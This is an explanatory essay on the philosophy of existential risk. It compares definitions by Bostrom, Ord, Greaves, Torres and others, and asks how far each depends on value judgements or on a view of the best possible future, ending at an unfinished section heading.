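# Can existential risk be defined without a view of the best possible future?

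## What is existential risk, and what would it mean to define it without values?

An existential risk is a chance that humanity will die out, or survive but permanently lose most of what it could have become. Researchers apply the term to dangers such as nuclear war, engineered viruses, asteroid impacts and badly designed artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its present meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), and a small academic literature has since tried to define exactly what it covers.

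Whether humanity has died out seems to be a question for biologists, but deciding whether it has lost its potential requires judging which possible futures were worth having and how many of them it can lose before the loss is drastic. Critics, including the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, object that the usual definitions bring a contested moral outlook into what should be a scientific category. This objection is hard to assess because a definition can be free of values in one sense but still depend on them in another.

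### The definitions of 2002, 2013 and 2020

In 2002, Bostrom started by sorting risks on a grid, according to whether they affect one person, a local group or everyone, and whether the harm is endurable or terminal. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, and genocide is terminal but local. A car theft and a fatal car crash are both personal risks, but only the crash is terminal.

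In Bostrom's sense, "terminal" covers more than death. A life sentence in prison is terminal because it permanently ruins the prisoner's chances of the sort of life he aspires to, even though he remains alive. Permanence matters as much as severity. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. The formal definition includes both permanence and severity, covering any risk whose "adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

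Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013) reworded the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. In this version, a risk is existential if it threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic destruction ...". Most people cite this version, which adds the words "premature" and "desirable". "Premature" is there because every civilisation eventually ends. If a civilisation achieves much of what it could and then perishes in the heat death of the universe, Bostrom counts that as a success rather than an existential catastrophe.

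"Desirable" is the more troublesome addition. In 2002 Bostrom used the word only to describe one sub-category, and he warned that nobody can tell which scenarios belong in it without knowing what is desirable. By 2013 the word was part of the general definition.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes this definition alongside Bostrom's, which is longer. Ord doesn't need to mention extinction separately, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. He also omits the word "desirable", but this settles little about whether the definition depends on values, because it now rests entirely on what "potential" means, and Ord deliberately declined to specify how the set of possible futures determines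 our potential. He also left the threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains.

### The chance and the event

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) distinguishes an existential catastrophe, which is a type of possible event, from an existential risk, which is the risk that such an event will happen. Other writers often confuse the two. Convergence Analysis illustrates the confusion with an assumption in a paper on pandemics, that each pandemic of a certain kind had a "one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this is odd, since any global pandemic surely carries at least a tiny risk of extinction. The intended claim was presumably that one such pandemic in ten thousand would cause an existential catastrophe.

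The trouble with values lies mostly in deciding which outcomes count as catastrophes. Estimating an event's probability may be very difficult, but the difficulty is mainly about evidence. Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because people at the time could not rule the disaster out. Once everyone accepts that burning the atmosphere would be a catastrophe, that judgment doesn't depend on ethics.

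There is one exception, which Bostrom introduced in 2013. He allows for cases in which everyone knows exactly what will happen and the only doubt is the moral one of whether it would be terrible. Such a case may count as an existential risk even if the outcome would in fact be harmless.

### Bostrom's four classes and his own verdict

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. All four refer to technological maturity, his term for productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

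| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilisation collapses after a nuclear war and nobody ever manages to rebuild it |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Machines without consciousness replace people and run a rich economy that nobody is there to enjoy |
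| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good | A flourishing civilisation meets hostile extraterrestrials and loses |

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) instead classifies existential catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form with little or no value. He calls the last an unrecoverable dystopia.

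Of these categories, Bostrom wrote that extinction and permanent stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination are normative. The concept of existential risk is therefore partly evaluative. By "dismally" flawed, he means that an outcome allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realised, and nobody can apply that test without some idea of what is valuable.

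Bostrom did not regard this as a defect. He points out that democracy is a similar concept. Anyone can see without a political philosophy that a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy, but classifying some regimes requires taking a stand on a normative issue. Not all value judgements are controversial, either. His example is a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological powers lying unused. He plausibly expects general agreement that this would be a dismal failure, and an existential catastrophe if nobody reversed it, although he chose an easy case.

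For Bostrom, a risk is by nature a prospect that somebody judges negatively, so what counts as a risk depends on a standard of evaluation. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, takes the same view of both "risk" and "disaster", and writes of "purported" risks where he doubts that the outcome would be bad. If they are right, calling extinction a risk involves a value judgement, even if the criteria for extinction are descriptive.

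Yet Bostrom also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. He counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including those that would be fairly benign under some theories of value. An existential catastrophe might even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. The two claims are compatible if the criteria determine what belongs in the category and the negative judgement comes from the word "risk". A pessimist who thinks humanity would be better off extinct can then agree that extinction would be an existential catastrophe but refuse to call its prospect a risk.

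Bostrom changed his mind about this. In 2002 he held that if it really were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer argued, then collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. His later position makes the extinction category more descriptive, but it also means that an event can be called a "catastrophe" even if nothing bad has happened.

### Axiology, the total view and expected value

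An axiology is a theory of what makes one state of the world better than another. Axiologies disagree, for instance, about whether adding a happy person makes the world better. On the total view it does, because this axiology ranks futures by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. Ten billion good lives are therefore better than five billion equally good ones, whether or not any of these people exist yet.

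The expected value of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is used to rank choices whose results are uncertain. A rescue plan with a one in ten chance of saving a thousand people, and no other effects, has an expected value of a hundred lives.

Together the two ideas imply that even a tiny reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at any one time. That comes to 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of normal length, which is his most conservative estimate. If a policy lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, its expected value is 10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8, a hundred million lives. If the future also contains minds that run on computers, his estimate of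 the number of future lives rises from 10^16 to 10^52 or more.

Bostrom assumes a simplified total view without trying to prove it. Other axiologies give smaller numbers or none. Greaves notes that it is much less clear how bad extinction would be on "person-affecting" views, which tie the goodness of an outcome to whom it is good or bad for. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering are also less likely to imply that extinction would be bad. But Bostrom also collects reasons for preventing existential catastrophe that do not depend on adding up welfare, such as loyalty to humanity as a shared project and a duty to hand on what earlier generations left us. He concedes that moral theories that agree on preventing catastrophe may differ greatly about how much priority prevention deserves.

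### Three strengths of independence

Famine is a useful comparison because it is terrible but people still measure it. Suppose an agency declares a famine whenever deaths from hunger in a district exceed a fixed number per ten thousand people per day. A clerk with the right figures could apply this rule without any opinion on whether hunger is bad. The rule is *value-free*, meaning it requires no value judgement.

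Suppose instead that the agency declares a famine whenever a food shortage gravely harms a population. "Harm" is a value word, so the clerk now has to make a value judgement. But a bishop, a utilitarian and a libertarian will all agree that starving to death is a harm. The rule is *neutral among contested values*, because it requires only judgements that nearly all moral views share.

Both rules are *independent of the optimum*, meaning that they require no view of the best possible state of affairs, in this case the ideal diet. A small change would remove this independence. If a famine were defined as a situation in which people eat far less well than they possibly could, the clerk would have to know what the best possible diet is to apply the rule.

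A rule can also be contested even if it does not depend on a view of what is best. If the agency counts mass starvation among wild deer as a famine, many people will object that animals do not matter in the same way, and that objection has nothing to do with ideal diets. So showing that a definition relies on disputed values does not show that it relies on a theory of the best future.

*Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an online essay on the terminology, holds that whether a scenario counts as an existential catastrophe depends on one's moral theory. On this view the definition is not value-free and probably not neutral, but it doesn't require a view of the best possible future. A comment below the essay goes further and equates the destruction of humanity's potential with losing the possibility of ever creating something close to the best possible future,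 which makes that future part of the definition. Bostrom's word "desirable" does not by itself require this, since people can find a development desirable without knowing which development would be the most desirable.

### Three places where values can enter

Values can enter a definition through its words, through the judgement needed to apply it, and through the reason for defining the category. People discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad, Greaves writes, but this does not mean the definition has to contain evaluative concepts. She calls a definition "purely descriptive" if it contains none. The death-rate rule for famine is purely descriptive, although nobody would collect the figures unless they thought starvation mattered.

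Applying a definition can require a moral judgement even when its wording seems neutral. Ord's definition contains no openly moral term, but he holds that merely locking in the present state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it. Convergence Analysis quotes his comparison with parents who choose not to educate their child, where nobody suffers at the time but the loss may still be catastrophic. Saying that the child has lost something requires a view of what an education is good for. Greaves similarly concludes that whether a definition based on potential is descriptive depends on how "potential" is defined, and that the more plausible ways of defining it are at least partly evaluative.

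Bostrom's 2013 paper uses the total view most visibly to argue that existential risk should have priority. His definition does not mention sums of welfare, so an objection to adding up welfare is not by itself an objection to the definition. However, the reason for giving existential risk priority can affect the choice of criteria for defining it. Greaves observes that anyone who replaces evaluative language with a descriptive substitute relies on their own beliefs about which cases are important, and that a person with other beliefs may find that the substitute misses the point. Bostrom's descriptive test for extinction is open to this suspicion because he had to choose the milestone before which extinction counts as premature.

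## Do definitions based on extinction avoid value judgements?

Biologists can establish that the dodo is extinct without judging whether its extinction was bad. If "existential catastrophe" simply meant human extinction, we should likewise be able to identify one without a theory of the good future. Greaves begins her survey of definitions with this idea. Under her Candidate Definition 1.1, an event is an existential catastrophe if and only if it is the extinction of the human species.

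The biological definition of human extinction is value-free. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Finneron-Burns explains that, to a scientist, *Homo sapiens* is the only surviving species of its genus and becomes extinct when its last member dies. The boundaries between species are blurred, so some cases would be hard to classify. But biologists who disagree about whether a population still belongs to *Homo sapiens* are arguing about genes and interbreeding, not ethics.

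Greaves still rejects the definition because it includes the end of humanity no matter how late it happens, and the end of the species no matter what replaces it. She changes the definition to fix both problems, but each change can introduce value judgements.

### When is an extinction premature?

Like Bostrom, Greaves adds the word "premature" because humanity will die out eventually and only an early end would be a catastrophe. But an extinction can only be premature relative to some reference point, and her final definition does not name one.

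A definition based on premature extinction could avoid value judgements by using a calendar date. For example, it could define an existential catastrophe as the extinction of humanity before the year 2200, which roughly fits Greaves's description of the worry as extinction in the next century or two. But the date is arbitrary, because a virus that killed everyone in 2201 would not count. Alternatively, an extinction could count as premature if it happens before the laws of nature make it unavoidable. This is also value-free, but it makes nearly every extinction premature. If humanity flourished for trillions of years and then chose to go extinct a century before it had to, that would be an existential catastrophe under this definition.

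Bostrom uses a milestone, technological maturity, to define his extinction class. He adds in a footnote that humanity can achieve its "capability potential" and then die out without falling into that class. Capability is different from goodness, so this reading keeps evaluative words out of the definition.

When people call a death premature, they usually mean that a life ended before it had run its natural course. Ord applies this idea to humanity, which he describes as still in its infancy, with 200,000 years behind it and trillions of years ahead. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Maheshwari sets out an objection by the philosopher James Lenman. Today is humanity's childhood if humanity lasts another million years, but its old age if humanity dies out tomorrow. We call a six-year-old's death premature because we know how long people normally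 live, but there are no other humanities to compare ours with.

Ord himself, though, uses the fossil record of species similar to ours to estimate natural risks, and their normal lifespan would be a value-free reference point. It would be of little use to him, because humanity could die out at the end of a normal lifespan with trillions of years of possible history still to come. Maheshwari suggests he could reply instead that humanity has the goal of fulfilling its potential, so dying out before then would resemble the death of an infant. She then asks how anyone would establish that humanity had fulfilled its potential, or that it hasn't done so already. An answer would have to specify which achievements count, and people disagree about that. If fulfilment means coming close to the best that humanity could do, the definition also depends on the optimum.

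### Which successors count as human?

Greaves's other objection to Definition 1.1 is that what matters is certain properties humans have, not the species itself. She gives two reasons for thinking that human extinction would be a greater loss than that of another species. Humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being, and their intelligence has allowed them to develop technologies that raise populations and living standards and might one day take them beyond Earth. If other beings with the same properties took over, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Greaves therefore replaces "the human species" with intelligent and sentient life, where "sentient" means able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain.

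Adding "on Earth" to the definition would be a mistake, because people might be living equally well on other planets after Earth became uninhabitable. But the definition can't ignore location altogether, because the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation far away shouldn't prevent the death of everyone here from counting as a catastrophe. Greaves settles on Candidate Definition 1.2, under which an existential catastrophe is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

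Greaves classes definitions of this type as purely descriptive, and their wording is, provided that "premature" has a descriptive reference point. Bostrom explains "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture, which can be checked empirically. There is no agreed test for sentience, but whether a machine feels pain is still a question of fact. Greaves does make a value judgement when she chooses these properties, because she chooses them for their moral relevance. Nearly everyone shares her judgements that a person matters no less on Mars and that the ability to suffer has moral importance. Her judgement that membership of the species doesn't matter is more controversial.

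Finneron-Burns rejects that judgement. Drawing on a distinction made by the philosopher Bernard Williams, she argues that whether humans or robots do the science and write the music may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but may matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. In her view, the survival of intelligent life without any humans would be no better than human extinction. Someone who agrees with her could still apply Definition 1.2 correctly, since this requires only facts about intelligence and sentience, but would think that it picks out the wrong events. The choice of criteria therefore depends on contested values, but not on the optimum, because nobody has to know how good sentient life could become to see whether any is left.

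Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. Bostrom requires intelligence but not sentience. Ord, as quoted in MichaelA's *Existential risks are not just about humanity* (2020), includes any new kinds of moral agents that humanity gives rise to. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, in a paper cited in Torres's *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants "with at least comparable moral status". This last version is evaluative in its wording as well as its motive, because deciding which beings have comparable moral status requires taking a position in ethics.

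"Earth-originating intelligent life" would also include any intelligent species that evolved here after humanity died out. If one did, human extinction would be only an interruption under a literal reading of Bostrom's phrase. He clearly doesn't intend this, and he points out that such a species might never evolve, or might lack the qualities that we have reason to value. MichaelA prefers the wording humanity "or its descendants", which solves the problem by relying on ancestry, a matter of fact.

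The philosopher Émile Torres has catalogued the different things that "human extinction" can mean. Writing in Salon (2023) before the publication of the book *Human Extinction*, Torres counted at least six types and defined three of them:

- **Terminal extinction** happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever.
- **Final extinction** happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever and leaves no successors.
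- **Normative extinction** happens if humanity has successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that we value.

Terminal extinction is Definition 1.1 with permanence added, and it is value-free. Final extinction is also value-free as long as "successor" refers to ancestry or to whoever takes our place. However, nobody can apply normative extinction until someone names the missing attribute, and different people might name consciousness, moral agency or religious faith. Greaves's Definition 1.2 covers both final extinction and one version of normative extinction, in which successors must have intelligence and sentience. A person who valued faith above all could write an equally descriptive definition that produced very different results.

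Under Torres's minimal definition, human extinction has occurred if instances of "humanity" existed at one time and none exist at some later time. This does not specify what counts as "humanity". If it means Bostrom's Earth-originating intelligent life, then an artificial superintelligence that killed everyone and carried on by itself would not have caused human extinction, because it would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. Torres comments that such an event would be more like genocide than like the murder of everyone.

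Two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction and want opposite things. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) describes one person who wishes to preserve *Homo sapiens* and another who would welcome its replacement by a species they consider superior. The philosopher Derek Shiller, quoted by Finneron-Burns, defends a version of the second position. He argues that if artificial minds would live much better lives than we do, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them. On a definition of "human" broad enough to include those minds, Shiller is arguing that one generation of humans should replace another, while on the narrow definition he is arguing for human extinction.

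### Four test cases

The definitions come apart most clearly when we apply them to particular futures.

| Case | Definition 1.1 (*Homo sapiens*) | Bostrom's extinction class | Greaves's Definition 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People gradually evolve into a new species | Extinction | Not extinction | Not extinction, if the new species is intelligent and sentient |
| Intelligent machines without consciousness replace people | Extinction | Not extinction | Extinction, if premature |
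| A few thousand survivors can never recover | Not extinction while they last | Not extinction while they last | Not extinction while they last |
| Humanity dies out painlessly after a billion years | Extinction | Extinction only if humanity never reached technological maturity | Depends on the meaning of "premature" |

*Homo sapiens* could gradually evolve into another species without anyone dying early, and with every child resembling its parents. Definition 1.1 counts this as an existential catastrophe, which is hard to accept. Bostrom thinks such a change might be very desirable, and suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature may itself be an existential catastrophe. A world government that kept the species exactly as it is would then prevent an existential catastrophe under Definition 1.1 but might cause one under Bostrom's account. This disagreement is about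 what is worth preserving, which biology can't settle.

Bostrom gives a takeover by unconscious machines as an example of a flawed realization, so he needs a value judgement to condemn it. Greaves can call it extinction, because nobody sentient remains. But she concedes in a footnote that the machines might go on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives, in which case their takeover need not have been an existential catastrophe. She explains that she fundamentally wants many beings with high welfare to exist throughout the long future. Her definition uses sentience as a descriptive stand-in for that aim, so it fails when the aim can be met in some other way.

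Part of the question about the few thousand survivors is genetic. Too small a population lacks the genetic diversity to persist, and Torres reports that the minimum may be as low as 150 people or as high as 40,000. A few thousand falls within that range. If they are too few, humanity will die out later, and the war or plague that killed everyone else will have caused it. If there are enough of them, they could live by subsistence farming for as long as the planet allows. None of the three definitions counts that as extinction, though a forecaster could decide to treat any population below a certain number as extinct.

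Finneron-Burns thinks this is the wrong result. In her more extreme version, perhaps only one man and one woman survive, able to feed themselves and reproduce but not to rebuild the population. A classical total utilitarian would prefer this to extinction if the survivors' lives were good, because a few good lives add up to more than none. But she doubts that people who worry about existential risk would be comforted to hear that a few happy people had survived. She also describes two other cases in which people remain but humanity seems to be over. In one, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and in the other, everyone lives in misery. She proposes defining humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so that all three cases count as its extinction.

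This matches many people's reactions, but "flourishing" is an evaluative word. To apply the definition to the three thousand farmers, someone would have to judge whether they were flourishing. Finneron-Burns thinks that a very small population would be unlikely to flourish or to continue scientific and cultural progress. But people lived without organised science for most of their history, and few would conclude that humanity did not yet exist. Her definition also counts ten billion people living in misery as a case of extinction, so we could no longer use the word "extinction" to distinguish everyone being dead from everyone suffering.

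The painless end after a billion years tests the word "premature". A billion years is about five thousand times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Bostrom would still call the extinction premature if humanity had never reached technological maturity. If it had, its end would fall outside the extinction class, and he would ask whether humanity had first realised "a reasonably large part of its potential for desirable development". He also estimates that a civilisation starting from one planet would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually obtain. By that measure, humanity would have barely begun, and a painless end after a billion good years could be an existential catastrophe. But to conclude that it was one, Bostrom has to compare the value of what happened with the value of what could have happened, which is a value judgement and comes close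 to requiring a view of the best future.

### The case for keeping to *Homo sapiens*

If every change to the definition brings in disputed values, it may be better to leave the definition as it is. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that the study of posthuman or artificial successors belongs under the heading of existential risk. They argue that researchers can study the existing species empirically, which makes a science of the subject possible. Researchers can also ask existing people what future they want, which they can't do with a species that doesn't exist yet.

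Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into four subjects. Extinction ethics would study whether human extinction is good or bad, and existential ethics would compare the merits of different societies and futures. The other two, which lend themselves to scientific risk analysis, would study what contributes to global catastrophes and what contributes to human extinction. A virologist could estimate the chance that an engineered disease kills everyone without first deciding whether future people have a claim to exist. The division would also clear up a confusion among journalists, who repeatedly report Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of human extinction, although his concept also covers collapse and dystopia.

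Choosing *Homo sapiens* does not imply that only this species matters. A demographer can study the population of Belgium without believing that Belgians are more valuable than the French. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective and value-laden, but they hope to make it more objective by defining terms precisely, stating assumptions openly and keeping the ethics separate where possible.

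Greaves objects that any definition based on extinction alone leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad. She gives three examples. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, with no advanced civilisation ever emerging again. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most people in misery. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction happen sooner. In all three cases humanity survives, but the total welfare of future people falls enormously.

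This doesn't refute Cremer and Kemp, who could study each of these outcomes under another heading. Greaves wants a single concept because the same technologies that could wipe people out could also produce these other outcomes. She defines an existential catastrophe as any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. But saying that a permanent dictatorship is "about as bad" as extinction means comparing their values, so anyone who adopts this wider concept has given up a purely descriptive definition.

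The benchmark also works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves assumes it would, while acknowledging that some people disagree. Those people may still want a word for outcomes like the permanent dictatorship, but they would need a different benchmark. For example, someone might not regret human extinction because it would end the harm that people do to animals. Greaves suggests that this person could leave animals out of the calculation and measure catastrophes by how much of the intrinsic value of human lives would be lost.

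### Whether extinction is bad

Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which people disappear, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short against people's will. The dispute about the badness of extinction is mostly about whether Being Extinct adds to it.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second ends human history. Torres illustrates the disagreement with a graph in which the badness of a disaster rises with the number of deaths. When the last person dies, the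 line can level off, jump up or turn down, depending on one's view of Being Extinct.

On what Torres calls "equivalence views", extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. Torres broadly accepts such a view, which implies that nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely chose not to have children. The utilitarian Jan Narveson reached the same conclusion because he thought that an outcome can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for somebody. Torres also cites an earlier paper in which Finneron-Burns reached a similar result from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argued that existing people could not reasonably reject a principle that allowed extinction if the extinction did not harm their interests without their consent. People who hold equivalence views disagree about whether it would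 be bad if everyone died instantly and without pain, because some think that death harms the person who dies even when it doesn't hurt.

Parfit thought extinction would be much worse than a catastrophe that left some survivors, and on the total view the difference is vast. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a constant population and an average lifespan of a hundred years, another 500 trillion people could live on Earth. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted what the total view implies about extinction. He saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought that if everyone refused to have children, it would be the greatest of conceivable crimes.

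People can also regret Being Extinct without adding up welfare. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. Friendship, music, jokes and family celebrations would disappear with us, so anyone who values them has a reason to regret extinction that does not depend on how many people might have lived. Scheffler also thinks that people who knew the end was near would lose interest in much of what gives their lives value, which would make Going Extinct worse as well. Lenman, by contrast, thinks it matters little when humanity dies out, as long as this does not happen too soon, according to Bostrom's summary.

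Those who hold pro-extinctionist views think Being Extinct would be better than carrying on. David Benatar argues that pain is bad and pleasure is good, but that where nobody exists, the absence of pain is good while the absence of pleasure is not bad, so an empty world is better. Torres reports that Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction" from "dying-extinction" and accepts only the latter, which people would bring about by not having children. He allows that the last generations might have to create some new people to spare themselves a miserable end. Knutsson, who gives priority to reducing suffering, calls an empty world the best possible one but declines to call it good. He could consistently think extinction an improvement and still regard the outcome as very bad.

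Others want humanity to end for the sake of animals or ecosystems. Greaves notes that some people who share the total utilitarian's concern for overall welfare reach this conclusion because they think the suffering humans cause other species outweighs human happiness.

None of these philosophers needs a special definition of extinction to state their view. Sidgwick and Benatar could agree on when humans went extinct and still disagree about whether the world had become much worse or somewhat better. This is good evidence that whether extinction has happened and how bad it is are separate questions. They must mean the same thing by "human", however. Torres observes that some views that treat extinction as an enormous loss count as pro-extinctionist if "human" is defined narrowly, because their supporters would be content to see *Homo sapiens* replaced by something else.

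The same disagreement limits Cremer and Kemp's claim, made in favour of studying extinction, that most people would agree on avoiding it. Most would agree on avoiding a violent extinction. Even Benatar would condemn an engineered plague, and only fringe organisations such as the Gaia Liberation Front openly support mass killing. But this agreement concerns the suffering and the deaths, which would also be bad in a disaster that left survivors. It doesn't extend to a peaceful extinction, and it doesn't show that losing the last one per cent of humanity would be worse than losing any other one per cent.

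### What a value-free definition costs

Among definitions based on extinction, only one that refers to the extinction of *Homo sapiens* avoids value judgements in both its wording and its application, since applying it does not require a disputed view of which successors matter. Adding a fixed date can exclude the very distant future without introducing a value judgement.

The extinction-based definition is a limited account of existential catastrophe. It includes a slow and happy evolution into another species, but excludes a permanent worldwide dictatorship and a ruined civilisation that never recovers. It also does not explain why anyone should prevent the events it covers. A researcher could use it to estimate the probability that an engineered virus will kill everyone, but would need a separate moral argument to persuade a government that preventing the last death matters more than preventing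 the one before it.

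## Is failing to reach technological maturity a value-free test?

Most definitions based on extinction leave out cases where civilisation is ruined and never recovers. Bostrom covers these cases with his class of permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. If the criteria for this class are purely descriptive, as he maintains, a definition could include these cases alongside extinction without using any value words.

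### What counts as mature

A technologically mature civilisation, with productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum, could presumably send self-replicating probes to settle other star systems, redesign human bodies and run detailed copies of human brains on computers. Bostrom explains in a footnote that these technologies only have to be available, meaning that the civilisation could develop them easily and quickly if it chose to, so a civilisation that could settle the galaxy but preferred to stay at home would still be technologically mature.

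The test is descriptive in its wording and very nearly value-free in use. It refers to a maximum, but of what people can do, which is different from how well they live. Someone who hates machines could apply it as accurately as an engineer. The difficulties are mostly factual, since nobody knows the limits of technology and we may be unable to imagine some of the capabilities involved. "Productivity" is a little harder to apply without value judgments. If one economy is better at growing food and another at building rockets, an economist ranking them has to decide how much food a rocket is worth. But a civilisation near the physical limits could outproduce ours in both, so this choice would rarely change the result.

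The 2002 version was less neutral. Bostrom then called this class "crunches" and defined it as the permanent thwarting of humankind's potential to develop into posthumanity, roughly a civilisation of beings with far greater abilities than ours. One of his examples was technological arrest, in which the transition to posthumanity proves so difficult that we never complete it. Under the 2013 wording, an obstacle that nobody could ever overcome would lower the feasible maximum, so humanity might count as mature without overcoming it.

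### Three ways to stagnate

In an unrecovered collapse, humanity permanently loses much of its present technology and economic capacity. Bostrom thinks people would probably rebuild even after a global nuclear war, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain what would prevent rebuilding. The war might have destroyed a resource needed for recovery. Or someone might have discovered a way for tiny groups to bring down a civilisation, and nobody can erase that knowledge.

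Plateauing means that progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. A stable world government might cause this by forbidding further technological change. In a recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers until humanity dies out. This requires an unusual cause that is strong enough to destroy civilisation everywhere but too weak to kill everyone. It must also recur each time people rebuild, whatever they have learned from their predecessors. Bostrom considers both patterns less likely the longer they are supposed to last, because given enough time, humanity should either reach maturity or collapse for good.

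A plateau is also hard to classify as an existential catastrophe, because an existential catastrophe is supposed to be an event. Greaves observes that founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is naturally an event, while never founding one is a non-event. If a world government bans research, we can date the catastrophe to the ban, but if people gradually lose interest in research, there may be no event to date it to.

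### A billion good years

Cremer and Kemp consider a future in which humans live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, both this future and extinction in a near-term nuclear war are existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it odd to treat the two as morally equivalent.

Torres (2020), in *Is existential risk a useless category*, describes a similar society in more detail. Technology advances for another ten years, long enough to cure Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and heart disease. Life expectancy rises to 95 everywhere and the population settles at about 8 billion. Progress then stops for good, and people live in these conditions until the Earth becomes uninhabitable a billion years later. That comes to about 8 × 10^16 lives, with more opportunities for self-actualisation than people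 have ever had.

Neither society can easily escape the stagnation class. Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's requirement when they write that anything short of fully exploiting the available matter counts as failure, because the gardeners who could settle the galaxy but don't are already mature. (Bostrom would then ask whether they had used their abilities well, which is the evaluative test for a flawed realization.) But a society that has made no major progress in a billion years doesn't have those abilities. It would escape the class if it eventually resumed its progress and reached maturity, since Bostrom regards a delay of even several million years as brief, but both examples rule this out.

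Bostrom describes the other three classes as comparable in seriousness to extinction because of his estimates of the number of future lives. So although a category can contain things of very different seriousness, as "crime" includes both murder and shoplifting, that reply does not fit his account.

### From 10^16 lives to 10^52

The estimate of 10^16 lives covers only people on Earth. To get higher estimates, Bostrom includes planets around other stars. He calculates that the accessible universe could contain 10^34 years of biological human life if one star in a thousand has a planet that can support a billion people for a billion years. Each such planet provides 10^18 of those years, so the calculation implies about 10^16 habitable planets and 10^19 stars.

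Computers would use the same stars far more efficiently. Bostrom assumes that one star can power 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain performs 10^17, so each star could run 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^25 minds at once. Over an average star's life of five billion years, this gives 5 × 10^34 years of experience. For 10^19 stars, the total is about 5 × 10^53 years, close to his published figure of 10^54, which he converts to 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

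| What humanity could otherwise have become | Number of lives | Share realised by the billion-year society |
|---|---|---|
| People living on Earth | 10^16 | All of them |
| Biological people settled around other stars | 10^32 | 10^-16 |
| Minds running on computers around other stars | 10^52 | 10^-36 |

On the total view, if every life is equally good, the billion-year society therefore realises 10^16 ÷ 10^52 = 10^-36 of what was possible, the ratio of one gram to the mass of five hundred suns. Immediate extinction realises nothing, but as a share of the maximum, the difference between the two outcomes is negligible. The society's share stays tiny even if the largest figure is quite doubtful. Giving that figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right, as Bostrom does at one point, raises the share to about 10^-34. If minds on computers turned out to have no experiences, counting only the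 biological settlers would still give a share of 10^-16.

A total utilitarian would still prefer the stable society to a nuclear war that kills everyone. As a reply to Torres points out, a difference can be negligible compared with utopia without being negligible in absolute terms. The difference between these two outcomes is 10^16 good lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today, and a total utilitarian would give up a great deal to secure them. That answers the charge of moral equivalence, but the stable society is no less of a catastrophe by this standard, because it still loses practically everything.

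### Views on which little is lost

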